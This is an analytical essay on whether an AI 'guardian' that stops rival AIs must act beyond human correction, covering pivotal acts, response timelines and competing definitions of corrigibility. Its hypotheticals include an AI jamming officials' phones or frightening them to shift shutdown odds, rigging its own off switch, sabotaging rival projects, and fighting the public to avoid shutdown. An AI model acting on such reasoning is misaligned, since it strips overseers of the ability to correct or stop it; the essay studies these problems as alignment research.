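# Whether an AI that stabilises the world must act beyond human correction

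## The question and why it arises

Some plans for surviving the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence rely on one AI system, here called a guardian, to hold the others in check. Its stabilising task would be to keep careless or hostile people from building dangerous AI, stop dangerous AI from spreading, or beat it in a conflict. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about whether a guardian could do this while people kept the power to approve its actions, correct it and switch it off. The doubters think the work moves too fast, and involves too much that people cannot follow, for anyone to supervise it step by step. If they are right, whoever builds such a system has to choose between trusting the guardian's own values and accepting a protector that a less restrained opponent can beat.

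Suppose an AI guardian watches data centres for a group of governments, and at 3 a.m. it finds a program copying itself from one building to the next. There are two copies, and the number doubles every five minutes. The guardian could cut the buildings' network links, but one building also runs a hospital's records. It could break into the machines and wipe the copies, but some of the machines are in a country that never joined the scheme. It is required to get permission first. The five officials who can give it are asleep, and waking them and explaining the problem takes half an hour, by which time there are 128 copies.

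The officials are the guardian's principals, the people whose instructions and corrections it should accept. The rule that it must ask them first creates an approval loop, in which a person has to agree before the system acts. The self-copying program is a rival, meaning any hostile or uncontrolled AI system, or people using one, that the guardian has to stop.

The scene has some basis. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an uncontrolled AI could easily copy itself through the internet like a computer virus. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, describes a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents undergoing evaluation took thousands of separate actions at machine speed. Defenders have software that detects intrusions and carries out routine responses, but human analysts still judge which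 alerts are real and choose the remedy. That division of labour made sense while attackers also moved at human speed.

### Why one safe AI may not be enough

Building one safe AI does not make other developers' AIs safe. In a written conversation in September 2021, AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over what follows from this. Yudkowsky supposes that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's) becomes possible, and that developers can then scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels. In the best case, he thinks, only a very few actors will have it for the first three months to two years, few enough that all of them might hold back from scaling it up that far. After that, too many will have it, and one of them will scale it up far enough to destroy the world. So one of the first few must use that initial period to do something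 that stops the rest. Yudkowsky adds that this must require very advanced AI, because if people could do it unaided they could do it now, and he knows of nothing they could do now that would work.

Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, reaches a similar worry from the more hopeful assumption that developers do learn to align AI. He supposes that they make it intent-aligned, which means that it tries to do whatever its principals want. He expects this because people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's, and because he thinks instruction-following is easier to achieve than good values. Such systems then spread to more and more owners. Any owner can order an AI to hide, improve itself, build up robot factories and develop new weapons, and Herd thinks that whoever does this first probably wins. He compares the situation to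 a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by betraying the others although all would do better if they cooperated. In his version the parties play only once and their number keeps growing. He concedes that the nuclear standoff is fairly similar and that humanity has survived it, but notes that it has only nine participants.

In Herd's account, the rival can be an AI that perfectly obeys a vicious owner. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also puts less emphasis on an AI escaping control. He argues that the basic danger is the raw power that artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will confer, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. Aligning one system to its owner does not reduce that danger. Well-intentioned defenders may still fail because of what *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* calls the "many-to-one" problem, in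 which defenders must secure many weak points while an attacker needs to get through only one. The essay leaves open whether defensive AI could shift the balance in the defenders' favour.

### Pivotal acts

The strategy Yudkowsky has in mind is called a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Researchers now use it for good events that upset the current situation and secure a win, or make one far more likely. In the debate about guardians, it means more narrowly a single action that ends the period in which careless or hostile actors could cause a catastrophe with AI.

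The definition is deliberately strict because people who want funding or attention for a project can always find some way to link it to the fate of the world. Curing cancer does not count, nor does proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The Arbital entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which a few aces stand for superintelligences, red for good ones and black for ruinous ones. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, but one that slows the dealer by 1% is not. One candidate the entry lists is a limited AI that does assigned tasks and prevents any hostile superintelligence from arising, ideally only for a time and with tolerable collateral damage.

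A weak pivotal act would be one that an AI could perform while too weak to do great harm. Yudkowsky claims that nobody has named such an act because none exists. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team, speaking for themselves and not for the company, summarise his reasoning in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*: preventing every other AGI from existing takes a lot of power, and nothing that powerful is safe by virtue of being weak.

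Harmless AI is easy to find. Arbital's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but neither can stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. A better candidate is a tightly confined program that can only prove theorems chosen in advance, with other software checking each proof. However, nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a pivotal act did need only mathematics of this kind, he would immediately favour that approach over every other line of research.

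Yudkowsky's usual example of an act strong enough to stabilise the world is an AI that designs tiny self-replicating machines, releases them into the open air, and has them melt every GPU, the type of chip on which most advanced AI runs. He does not recommend this, because machines loose in the open world would have to get far too many details right. He says he has a more manageable act in mind, which he does not disclose. He uses the example to indicate how much power he thinks the job takes. An AI with that much power could also kill everyone, so its builders would be relying on having designed it not to.

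Instead of performing a pivotal act, a guardian might keep watch for years and deal with rivals as they appear, like the one in the 3 a.m. scene. The argument about human correction applies in either case.

### The argument in five premises

1. Stabilising tasks must be done, and only an AI can do them.
2. These tasks contain decisions that people cannot approve in time or cannot judge.
3. An AI that makes such decisions alone is relying on its own values.
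4. An AI that relies on its own values in this way is not corrigible.
5. A guardian that waits for approval loses to a rival that does not wait.

The conclusion is that people must either trust the guardian's values or accept defeat. According to premises 1 and 2, the guardian must decide whether to act or wait, and its principals cannot make that decision for it. Premises 3 and 4 describe what happens if it acts, and premise 5 describes what happens if it waits.

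The window argument and Herd's argument about spreading AGI both support the first half of premise 1. The second half rests on the idea that people cannot do the work unaided, whether that means enforcing a ban on new AGI projects, fending off cyberattacks or something more drastic.

Premise 2 contains two separate obstacles, time and understanding. In the scene, the officials are asleep and cannot be consulted in time. But even if they were awake, their approval would mean little if the guardian showed them a plan of several thousand steps, resting on a model of the rival that none of them could check. Steven Byrnes's *Four visions of Transformative AI success* describes both problems for AIs that act on their own judgement out in the world. There might be no human to ask, or no time to ask, or the decision might depend on background that people lack, or the situation might be so strange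 that people would not know what they wanted even with everything explained to them.

Other writers have approached this by studying the limits of human oversight. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that human operators' thinking speed, expertise and attention naturally limit what they could control, even in principle. It bases this on Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller needs at least as wide a range of possible actions as the thing it controls. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, warns that some traditional tools, such as emergency kill switches and rollbacks, may not work on AI agents, especially when the agents' actions are irreversible.

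Premise 3 concerns what determines an AI's decision when its instructions don't cover the case. Nobody told the guardian how to weigh a hospital's records against 126 more copies of a hostile program, and whatever makes it choose is, on this view, a value of its own. Byrnes points out that a helper AI at least has a clear aim, which is to do whatever its supervisor had in mind. When no supervisor has anything in mind, the AI lacks that aim. To act well without instructions, it would have to be value-aligned, meaning that it pursues good outcomes on its own account.

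According to premise 4, such a guardian is beyond correction. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises Soares and colleagues' definition of a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with attempts to shut it down or change its goals even though it has incentives to resist. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) calls for actions that are easy to reverse and abort, plainly visible, and comprehensible to a person who takes time to think about them. The scene falls far short of this, because nobody is taking time to think at 3.01, and by the time the officials wake, the hospital has been offline for half an hour and they have nothing left to approve. The premise also has a stronger reading, which concerns motive. If the guardian calculates that a pause would let the rival win, and it cares about the outcome for its own reasons, then those reasons count against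 letting anyone pause it.

The last premise is about competition. Byrnes expects people who give their AIs more authority to make fast decisions, for complicated reasons that no human can inspect, to gain an advantage over those who do not. They would end up with more of the world's resources, and the typical level of human supervision may fall quickly to zero. A rival can benefit without removing people entirely. *BlueSTAR* cites an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which an AI system did 80–90% of the work against about thirty targets and its human operators intervened at only four to six decision points.

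Byrnes also describes a habit of thought that the argument is meant to break. People worried about safety reassure themselves that humans will supervise the AIs extremely closely. Later, worried about hostile AIs, the same people reassure themselves that friendly AIs will think at enormous speed and draw on massive experience. Both may not be possible for the same system at the same time.

Trusting the guardian's values would be a large step. Byrnes thinks that once roughly human-level AIs do whatever they judge best, people will lose influence over the future within years, except where the AIs choose to consult them or leave them some protected space. The AIs' values would then be a single point of failure for everything. One commenter on Herd's essay says that if the values turn out to be wrong, there seems to be little anyone could do afterwards.

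### Who presses the argument and who resists it

The five premises come from several writers, most of whom accept only some of them. Yudkowsky supplies the first, but he asks for the least dangerous act that would suffice, not a guardian with a free hand. Byrnes comes closest to the whole argument, since he thinks autonomous good AIs would be a better match for bad ones than supervised helpers would, though he dislikes the prospect. Herd stresses the danger of waiting while AGI spreads, but he hopes the first governments or companies to hold obedient AGIs will use them to enforce a moratorium and only later build an AI that acts on its own values. Another commenter on his essay considers it "pretty inevitable" that good AIs will have to defend autonomously against bad ones, and therefore wants to give them a workable conscience beforehand.

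On the other side, Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, because aligned AIs could lower the risk by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the danger and using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. Most of the eight DeepMind alignment researchers agree that somebody has to end the period of acute risk, but not that a few actors must do so through a single unilateral act. Their own work aims at corrigible systems. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* proposes making responsiveness to human control the central aim of training, and the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch would replace the single act with a process shared by many institutions. In cyber defence, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) takes a middle position. It justifies letting software act without asking under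 listed conditions, including that the action is reversible, there is less time to decide than competent review would take, and delay itself helps the attacker.

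## What stabilising the world would involve, and how quickly

Whether people can approve a guardian's decisions in time depends on what the guardian is doing. In the 3 a.m. scene, a five-minute delay doubles the problem, while an inspector who suspects a company of secretly training a forbidden model has months. Both cases involve stabilising work, of which there are at least four kinds: enforcing a ban on dangerous AI, defending against a rival AI that is already running, countering fast attacks (through computer networks, disease or missiles), and deterring people from attacking in the first place.

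All four involve the same steps. Someone has to detect a threat, identify who is responsible, decide on a response and carry it out. Then someone has to maintain the result, because a ban works only while it lasts. Asking for permission does harm only when a decision is needed faster than a person can make it, which is true of one or two steps in most of this work.

### Work that takes months

A ban on training dangerous models gives enforcers the most time to act, because training is slow. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, and on current trends it expects developers to reach that limit by around 2027 (90% confidence interval: 2025 to 2029). An inspector who discovered a nine-month run at its halfway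 point could spend weeks establishing who owned the chips and persuading ministers to cut the power, and still have time to stop it.

Developers could finish sooner by using more chips. A bigger gap is that a ban on training doesn't cover models that already exist. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and someone who steals the file doesn't need to train a model. If the file is one terabyte, copying it takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second and a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. These are estimates, and a careful company would cap its outgoing traffic far below either speed. Even so, an enforcer could have nine months to stop a training run but only 13 minutes to stop a theft that makes the run unnecessary, and it couldn't be sure of recovering the stolen copy.

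Deterrence is also mostly slow. Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* gives nuclear weapons as an example of an attack that countries can do little about except threaten to retaliate. If a country's missiles would survive a first strike, its leaders can take days to decide how to respond, and they have good reason to, because hitting the wrong country would be another catastrophe. Tyre suggests, however, that machine learning may one day reveal the positions of the submarines that now guarantee retaliation. A government that expected to lose its submarines in the opening minutes would have to decide whether to retaliate while the other side's missiles were still in the air.

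### Work that takes minutes

An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps ten minutes. Satellites can detect a launch almost at once, and the launch site usually shows who fired a land-based missile, so nearly all the available time goes to deciding how to respond.

An engineered disease is slower. If cases double every three days, they multiply about a thousandfold in a month, but a day's argument among officials about closing the airports leads to only about 26% more cases. The more damaging delay is the days or weeks before anyone notices the outbreak.

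Attacks on computer networks leave the least time. According to CrowdStrike (2026), criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine to others on the same network, a measure security companies call "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) mentions one intrusion in which data began leaving the network within four minutes. CrowdStrike sells defences against such intruders, so it has a commercial interest in making them sound fast. But its figures describe criminals using the AI tools of 2025, and a rival AI of the kind that guardians are supposed to stop would presumably be no slower.

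The Hugging Face break-in shows that some steps can take much longer than others. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), the attack began on 9 July and ended on 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and on 21 July OpenAI said publicly that its own models were responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection around 11 July. So the defenders took about two days to notice the intruder and two more to remove it, but the public didn't learn whose it was for another eight. Even with AI doing most of the detection and analysis, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes, the defenders were far slower than the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data.

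Hugging Face stopped the attack without needing to know who was behind it. A guardian can cut a network link or cancel a password without knowing whether the intruder is a foreign army, a criminal or an escaped experiment. It does need to know before it retaliates, and in this case anyone who had retaliated in the first week would have been guessing at the attacker's identity.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the company will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem in its tests and will automatically pause the work if the problem isn't resolved. The average intruder tracked by CrowdStrike takes about that long to spread, so the harm may already have happened by the time staff read the alert, even if they read it promptly.

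Defending against a rival AI that is already running is like countering an intrusion, but the guardian must also find every copy. How long the guardian has depends on how quickly the rival copies itself. The overall limits in the table below are the time available before the harm is done or becomes much harder to undo. They come from the named source where there is one, and figures marked "est." are rough orders of magnitude.

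| Task | Overall limit | Detect (est.) | Attribute (est.) | Decide (est.) | Act (est.) | Keep it up (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a ban on large training runs | About 9 months at most, by the estimate of Epoch AI | Weeks to months | Weeks | Weeks | Days | Decades |
| Preventing theft of model weights | 13 minutes to 2 hours (est.) | Minutes | Can wait | Seconds to minutes | Seconds | Constant watch |
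| Defending against a rival AI already running | Minutes to days (est.) | Minutes to days | Can wait | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours | Until no copy is left |
| Countering an automated intrusion | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest, according to CrowdStrike | Seconds to minutes | Can wait | Seconds to minutes | Seconds | Constant watch |
| Countering a missile | 10 to 30 minutes (est.) | About a minute | Minutes | Minutes | Minutes | Constant watch |
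| Countering an engineered disease | Weeks (est.) | Days to weeks | Can wait | Days | Weeks | Months to years |
| Deterring attackers | Days to months, if the means of retaliation survive (est.) | Hours to days | Days to weeks | Days to weeks | Hours to days | Decades |

Premise 2, that people cannot approve these decisions in time or cannot judge them, may well be true of some rows and false of others, because the rows include times as different as 27 seconds and nine months. Even where an attack takes seconds, people have years beforehand to decide which systems to protect and what a guardian may do when an alarm goes off. Whether those early decisions are good enough depends on how well people can foresee the attack.

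### Melting the world's AI chips

Yudkowsky's example, in which tiny self-replicating machines melt every GPU, is in one respect the easiest act for humans to approve, though it sounds like the hardest, because a person has to give the order only once. On Yudkowsky's account, the builders would also have at least a few months to think. They could decide in advance which chips to target and how much damage they would accept to hospitals, telephone networks and anything else that relies on those chips. They could also decide whether to warn anyone and what should make the machines stop copying themselves.

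Once the machines are loose, whether to melt a particular chip is a question that comes up millions of times, and the chip may be in a data centre, a games console or a hospital scanner. No person could rule on these cases one by one. If the builders fix the rule in the design, so that the machines melt whatever matches a certain chemical pattern, the machines exercise almost no judgement. But the world contains things the designers did not think of. The AI could instead steer the machines as it learns what is going wrong, and then it would be making the recurring decisions itself.

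It is harder to say whether the people giving the order would understand what they were approving. Tyre quotes Yudkowsky's sketch of how a hostile superintelligence might start building such machines. It emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. That person has plenty of time but doesn't know what is happening. Officials considering a plan from a friendly AI would be better off, since the AI would be trying to explain it to them. But they would still be judging a design that no human could have produced, and nobody could test it at full scale first without the rest of the world noticing.

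Melting the chips would not be enough either, because the factories that make them and the knowledge of how to build more would remain. A single act would therefore turn into permanent enforcement, in which either the machines stay in the air for years, melting each new batch, or the guardian watches the factories.

### Sabotage, then surveillance

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd doubts that the first AGIs could build anything like this. If AI improves gradually, he expects a protective act to rely on ordinary methods, first hacking into rival projects' computers to sabotage them and then using elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. He thinks this might fail or escalate into nuclear war, and that the people in charge might lack the nerve to try it. One commenter on the essay adds that the act would be illegal, that AI companies generally obey the law, and that the United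 States did not stop the Soviet atomic project before it produced a bomb.

People could approve much of the sabotage beforehand. A government could spend weeks choosing the targets, the methods and the risk of war it was willing to run. The attacks would have to land at nearly the same time, because people running the other projects would disconnect their machines if they heard about the first attack. Inside each network, the software would have to make choices every few seconds, such as whether an alarm means someone has noticed it or whether a server is safe to wipe. The government could issue standing orders for these choices, letting the software take defined kinds of action without asking each time. For instance, it might allow the software to corrupt training data but require it to withdraw if it comes across a power station's controls.

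Surveillance consists almost entirely of recurring decisions. Somebody buys an unusual number of chips, or a warehouse uses more electricity than expected, and the guardian has to decide whether to look closer. If the suspect is planning a large training run, the guardian has months to ask a person. A committee could properly examine a few dozen suspects a year, but with thousands a day its members would end up approving whatever the guardian put in front of them, no matter how much time each case allowed. The difficulty for human approval is therefore the number of decisions, which depends on how widely the guardian has to look. Herd considers universal surveillance by a loose coalition of AGIs and the people directing them. He mentions Steve Omohundro's suggestion that a good public encryption system might preserve privacy, but does not know whether this is possible.

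Another commenter on his essay imagines how this could end. An AI with a sound conscience correctly concludes that it must sabotage dangerous projects. Most of the public does not believe in the danger, is furious at the interference, and tries to shut the AI down. The AI judges that humanity may die out if it loses, so it fights almost everyone and wins. Correction depends on whether the AI decides to stop when people tell it to, and that decision is not rushed, because public anger would take weeks or months to build. Giving people more time to object would not help, because the AI disobeys out of a belief that it knows better.

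### Whether someone strikes first

Herd's 2024 essay is mainly about what happens if nobody does any of this, and obedient AGIs spread until one owner orders an attack. He argues that better network security doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker's AI can bypass the networks and hide its factories underground or off the Earth. He adds that explosions are easier to set off by surprise than to stop. The methods of attack he lists include drone strikes on the people who control rival AIs, and faked messages that trick countries into launching nuclear weapons.

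Herd had said both that a protective act would be very difficult and that whoever attacks first probably wins. A commenter objected that these claims conflict, because a first attack that wins is itself the pivotal act. To win, the attacker would have to stop others from building new AIs, since otherwise it would soon lose its position to one of them. If the attacker could do that, the task was feasible, and well-meaning people could have done it too.

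Herd granted that the same abilities serve both purposes. But he argued that a successful act can still be difficult and bloody, so decent people will put it off until it is bloodier still, and the first to strike will tend to be the worst person with an AGI. A good person's first order, he wrote, would not be "Hide and create a superbrain and a robot army". The discussion changed his forecast, and two days after publication he added a note saying that the first groups to control AGIs would probably attempt a pivotal act before AGIs capable of improving themselves had spread, even if it was risky.

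The commenter is right that Herd cannot consistently claim that first strikes are easy for villains and impossible for everyone else. But a protective strike is harder than a hostile one. An attacker willing to kill most of humanity has fewer people left to worry about afterwards, and can use methods, such as provoking a nuclear war, that would defeat the purpose of a protective strike. The protector has to leave billions of people alive and stop all of them from building another AGI. Another commenter thinks the protector's task may be less demanding than it sounds, because preventing anyone else from taking over for the foreseeable future may be much easier than controlling the world for ever.

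Herd's worry about timid people is also about human approval, but it differs from the 3 a.m. scene, where the officials would have agreed if anyone had reached them in time. Herd's decent owners are awake, understand the situation and still say no, or not yet. An AI acting on its own values would not have to wait for them. But the villain's AI in Herd's story also waits for permission, and gets it. The two sides differ in how willing their owners are to do something terrible, and a government that wanted to act early would have months to decide.

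All of this assumes that attackers usually win. Tyre argues that this would make a pre-emptive act necessary only if there is some way of fighting in which attack beats defence, or in which a small advantage in intelligence makes up for a large disadvantage in resources. That way of fighting must also be cheap, or quiet enough to escape notice. To illustrate the trade-off between intelligence and resources, Tyre imagines two AIs commanding fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one would need to make up the difference. Cost matters because expensive weapons are easier to ban. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but they need scarce uranium and a complicated industry, which limits how many countries have them.

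If those conditions fail, Tyre thinks that many reasonably well-aligned AIs could defend the world together, provided that the strongest AI is not far ahead of the next and the defenders do not collude. But Tyre expects those first conditions to hold, because the attacker picks the method. Even if defence has the advantage at first, each new generation of AI scientists would make new weapons possible within months. One reader objected that Russia could also choose its methods but failed to overrun Ukraine, and that attack has seldom had such a decisive advantage. Tyre was unsure what to make of this, but suggested that few wars aim at annihilation, and that Russia could have destroyed Ukraine with nuclear weapons had that been its goal.

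If Tyre is right, reacting faster would not help the guardian much, because it would usually lose to an established rival. The guardian would have to stop people from building the rival, which is work that takes months. Acting quickly without permission is most useful in cases where defenders can win if they start soon enough. Another commenter on Tyre's essay proposes intervening slightly later than pre-emption, once people can tell that an AI is hostile but before it has the resources to do much harm. That interval could last for weeks if the rival needed factories. For the program in the 3 a.m. scene, it may have ended before the first official answered the phone.

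## Corrigibility, approval and autonomy

According to premise 4, an AI that decides for itself, on its own values, is not corrigible. In the 3 a.m. scene, this would mean that the guardian puts itself beyond human correction as soon as it cuts a cable without permission. Whether that is true depends on the meaning of "corrigible", which researchers define in several ways. Under some definitions the guardian could cut the cable, and do much more, and still be corrigible, while under others it would have to keep ringing the officials.

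### The 2015 definition

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the word its technical sense. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, including at least these:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
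4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new systems or rewrites itself, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

An agent can meet all four conditions without asking before it acts. The guardian could cut the cable at 3.00 and break into the foreign machines at 3.01, as long as it doesn't lie to the officials about it, lets them switch it off, and makes sure that any program it left in those machines will also stop when told. The list is a minimum, so a critic could argue that it should also include asking permission. But Soares and colleagues say that incorrigible behaviour should be prevented in any agent meant to have "significant autonomy", which would be odd if autonomy alone made an agent incorrigible.

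### Why a guardian might protect itself from its own off switch

Soares and colleagues also built a small mathematical model in which an agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent scores every possible outcome and chooses the action with the highest average score. It is hard to find a scoring rule that makes the agent stop when the programmers press the button but gives it no reason to prevent or cause the press.

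Suppose the guardian scores beating the rival at 10 and being shut down at 2, and there is a 40% chance that the officials will shut it down. Its expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. Jamming the officials' phones would cut the chance of a shutdown to 10%, but the effort would lower its score for beating the rival to 9. Its expected score would then be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it jams the phones. Making shutdown more attractive can backfire. If being shut down scores 20, the guardian expects 14 if it does nothing. With the same effort, it could instead frighten the officials until they are 90% likely to press the button, which raises its expected score to 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. If both outcomes score 10, the guardian does neither, because either would lower its expected score.

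Utility indifference makes the two scores equal. Call the agent's ordinary goal N and the goal of shutting down S. The agent scores N if nobody presses the button and S + f if somebody does, where f is the average score it expects from N without a press minus the average it expects from S with one. In the example, f is 10 − 2 = 8, which raises the score for shutdown from 2 to 10. Soares and colleagues prove that, until someone presses the button, such an agent behaves exactly as if nobody ever will. When someone presses it, the agent shuts down. A guardian built this way would defend the data centres at full speed without asking anyone, and would stop when told.

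It would also have two serious faults. First, it would not give up anything, however small, to keep its helpers under control. If the programs it sends into other machines ran slightly faster without a shutdown routine, it would leave the routine out. Second, it might arrange its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But if the agent builds an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, it values the bet at 10, because it averages only over cases in which the button isn't pressed, and in all of those the coin lands heads. A guardian with this flaw could rig its button to shut it down whenever it began to lose, which is when the officials would need it most.

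Soares and colleagues found no way of scoring that met all their requirements. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, later proved three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even at a cost to themselves. More hopefully, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that allows changes requested through designated channels, "without sacrificing performance". If the method worked for a guardian, wanting to beat a rival would no longer give it a reason to resist the people in charge.

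This bears on the stronger reading of premise 4, in which the guardian resists correction because it cares how the fight ends. That resistance is an engineering problem that researchers may or may not solve, and it would arise just as much in a guardian that asked permission for everything but still wanted to win.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks earlier work went wrong by adding corrigibility to an AI that already had another goal. To avoid conflict between the two, he and Ram Potham propose in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* an AI whose one overriding objective is to keep its principal able to understand, guide, correct and control it. It would stop and ask for advice before any irreversible or ambiguous decision.

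In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded discussion, Harms says a working off switch is not enough, because an AI may allow people to shut it down and still manipulate them. He compares a corrigible AI to a good personal assistant, who comes back to the boss with decisions the boss ought to make. He also separates AIs that are corrigible from AIs that are merely too weak to resist. Today's models cannot stop their developers from changing them, so their compliance is little evidence of what a stronger model would do. This distinction matters a lot for a guardian AI, since a system that can beat a rival AI could probably also keep five officials from reaching its off switch.

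The AI in Harms's scheme starts by assuming that any large change to the world is forbidden, and its principals approve actions as they go. He says that even curing cancer counts as bad by default, however sure the AI is that its principal wants cancer cured. The AI should want the principal to be able to cure cancer if they choose to. In the same way, a guardian of this kind would want the officials to be able to stop the rival, which is not quite the same as wanting the rival stopped.

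One of Harms's examples is close to the 3 a.m. scene. An AI can take an action that its principal values at 100 if it succeeds, but there is a 40% risk that it goes irreversibly wrong, which the principal values at −100. The opportunity will pass before the AI can ask. The action's expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so an AI that acted only on its principal's preferences might well go ahead. Harms's AI does nothing unless the principal ordered the action beforehand and understood the risk.

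The guardian can still act when nobody is around. Harms also tells of a servant who finds a candle burning in an empty room. She blows it out, because her master can relight it but can't recover the burned wax, and then reports what she did. By the same reasoning, the guardian could unplug a cable that an engineer can plug back in. It should prefer a small, reversible action that prevents an irreversible loss.

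The scheme faces two large objections. The first, which Harms accepts, is that an AI with no values of its own will also carry out terrible orders, once it has checked that the principal understands them. The second is that nobody knows how to build such an AI. Jeremy Gillen, Harms's opponent in the debate, agrees that corrigibility is a very good target but doubts that developers can reach it by finding the situations in which an AI misbehaves and patching them one by one. Harms thinks that nobody should be building superintelligence, and offers his plan as the least bad target if companies insist.

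### Reflection and instructions

Christiano uses "corrigible" more broadly, for an AI that serves the preferences its principals would hold on reflection, including their preference to stay informed and in control. Under this definition, the guardian could do anything the officials would endorse on reflection, without being asked. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, doubts that such an AI would always let people switch it off.

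Herd's intent-aligned AI follows instructions, and checks when it is unclear what its principal meant. It needs no separate mechanism for correction, because "stop" and "that isn't what I meant" are instructions too. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* describes instruction-following as the main target that developers are in practice already aiming at. Herd has become more confident that they will try it, but less confident that it is easy to achieve.

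What such a guardian may do unasked depends on what the officials told it. If they said "keep hostile programs out of our data centres", it may cut a cable without asking. It should check before breaking into machines in a country that never joined the scheme, because the instruction may not cover that. A commenter on the same essay raises a harder case, asking whether people could instruct such an AI to "take autonomous action to do the right thing". An AI that obeyed would be following instructions and acting on its own values at the same time, which premise 4 rules out. If the officials later said "stop", the AI might think that the right thing was to carry on. It would stay corrigible only if it treated the newer instruction as cancelling the older one.

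### Four things called autonomy

People use "autonomy" for at least four things that a guardian might do.

The officials might tell the guardian to stop the program and leave it to work out how. Every notion of corrigibility allows this, though Harms wants the AI to prefer obvious methods. In one of his examples, a servant told to do the laundry washes it herself rather than hire a cheap laundry service, which would get more done, because her master never had that plan in mind. A guardian with the same habits would block the program at the firewall even if it could think of a cleverer method.

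The disputed kind of action is one the AI might take before approval, such as cutting the cable before anyone has answered the phone. The 2015 conditions permit this, Harms permits it for small things that people can undo, and for Herd it depends on the orders.

The guardian might choose the objective itself. For example, the officials might ask it to protect some data centres, and it sets out to rid the world of all such programs. That contradicts Harms's notion outright, because the guardian would be pursuing something other than its principals' control. It doesn't strictly contradict the 2015 conditions if the guardian is honest about the change and lets the officials reverse it. The 2015 paper's mathematical model is stricter, since it requires an agent to pursue the goal its programmers wrote down until someone presses the button.

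Finally, it might resist correction by ignoring an order to stop, hiding copies of itself or lying about what it is doing. The 2015 definition excludes only this one of the four.

The argument for premise 4 starts with a guardian that acts before it has approval, because the officials are asleep, and ends with a guardian that resists correction. The stronger reading of the premise uses the guardian's motive to link acting before approval to resisting correction. That reading may be right about badly built guardians, but the link does not follow from the meaning of "corrigible".

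### Four versions of the scene

**The officials are asleep.** The 2015 conditions let the guardian do whatever it judges best, as long as it doesn't deceive the officials or get in their way when they wake. Harms's guardian would phone everyone and meanwhile take only steps that an engineer could undo in the morning. Suppose one of the two copies is in the building that runs the hospital's records. The guardian can safely disconnect the other building, but disconnecting the hospital might kill a patient, so it leaves that link alone. The remaining copy doubles six times in half an hour, and the officials wake to 64 copies instead of 128, which means the guardian has delayed the spread by only five minutes.

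Harms gives his AI one extra reason to act. A principal who is injured or captured can't correct the AI, so the AI has to protect its principals. A rival that threatened the officials' control of the guardian would count as such a danger. Even then, the AI would choose mild methods. In one of Harms's stories, the servant considers poisoning armed men who come looking for her master, but she rejects the idea because it could have lasting consequences and misleads them instead.

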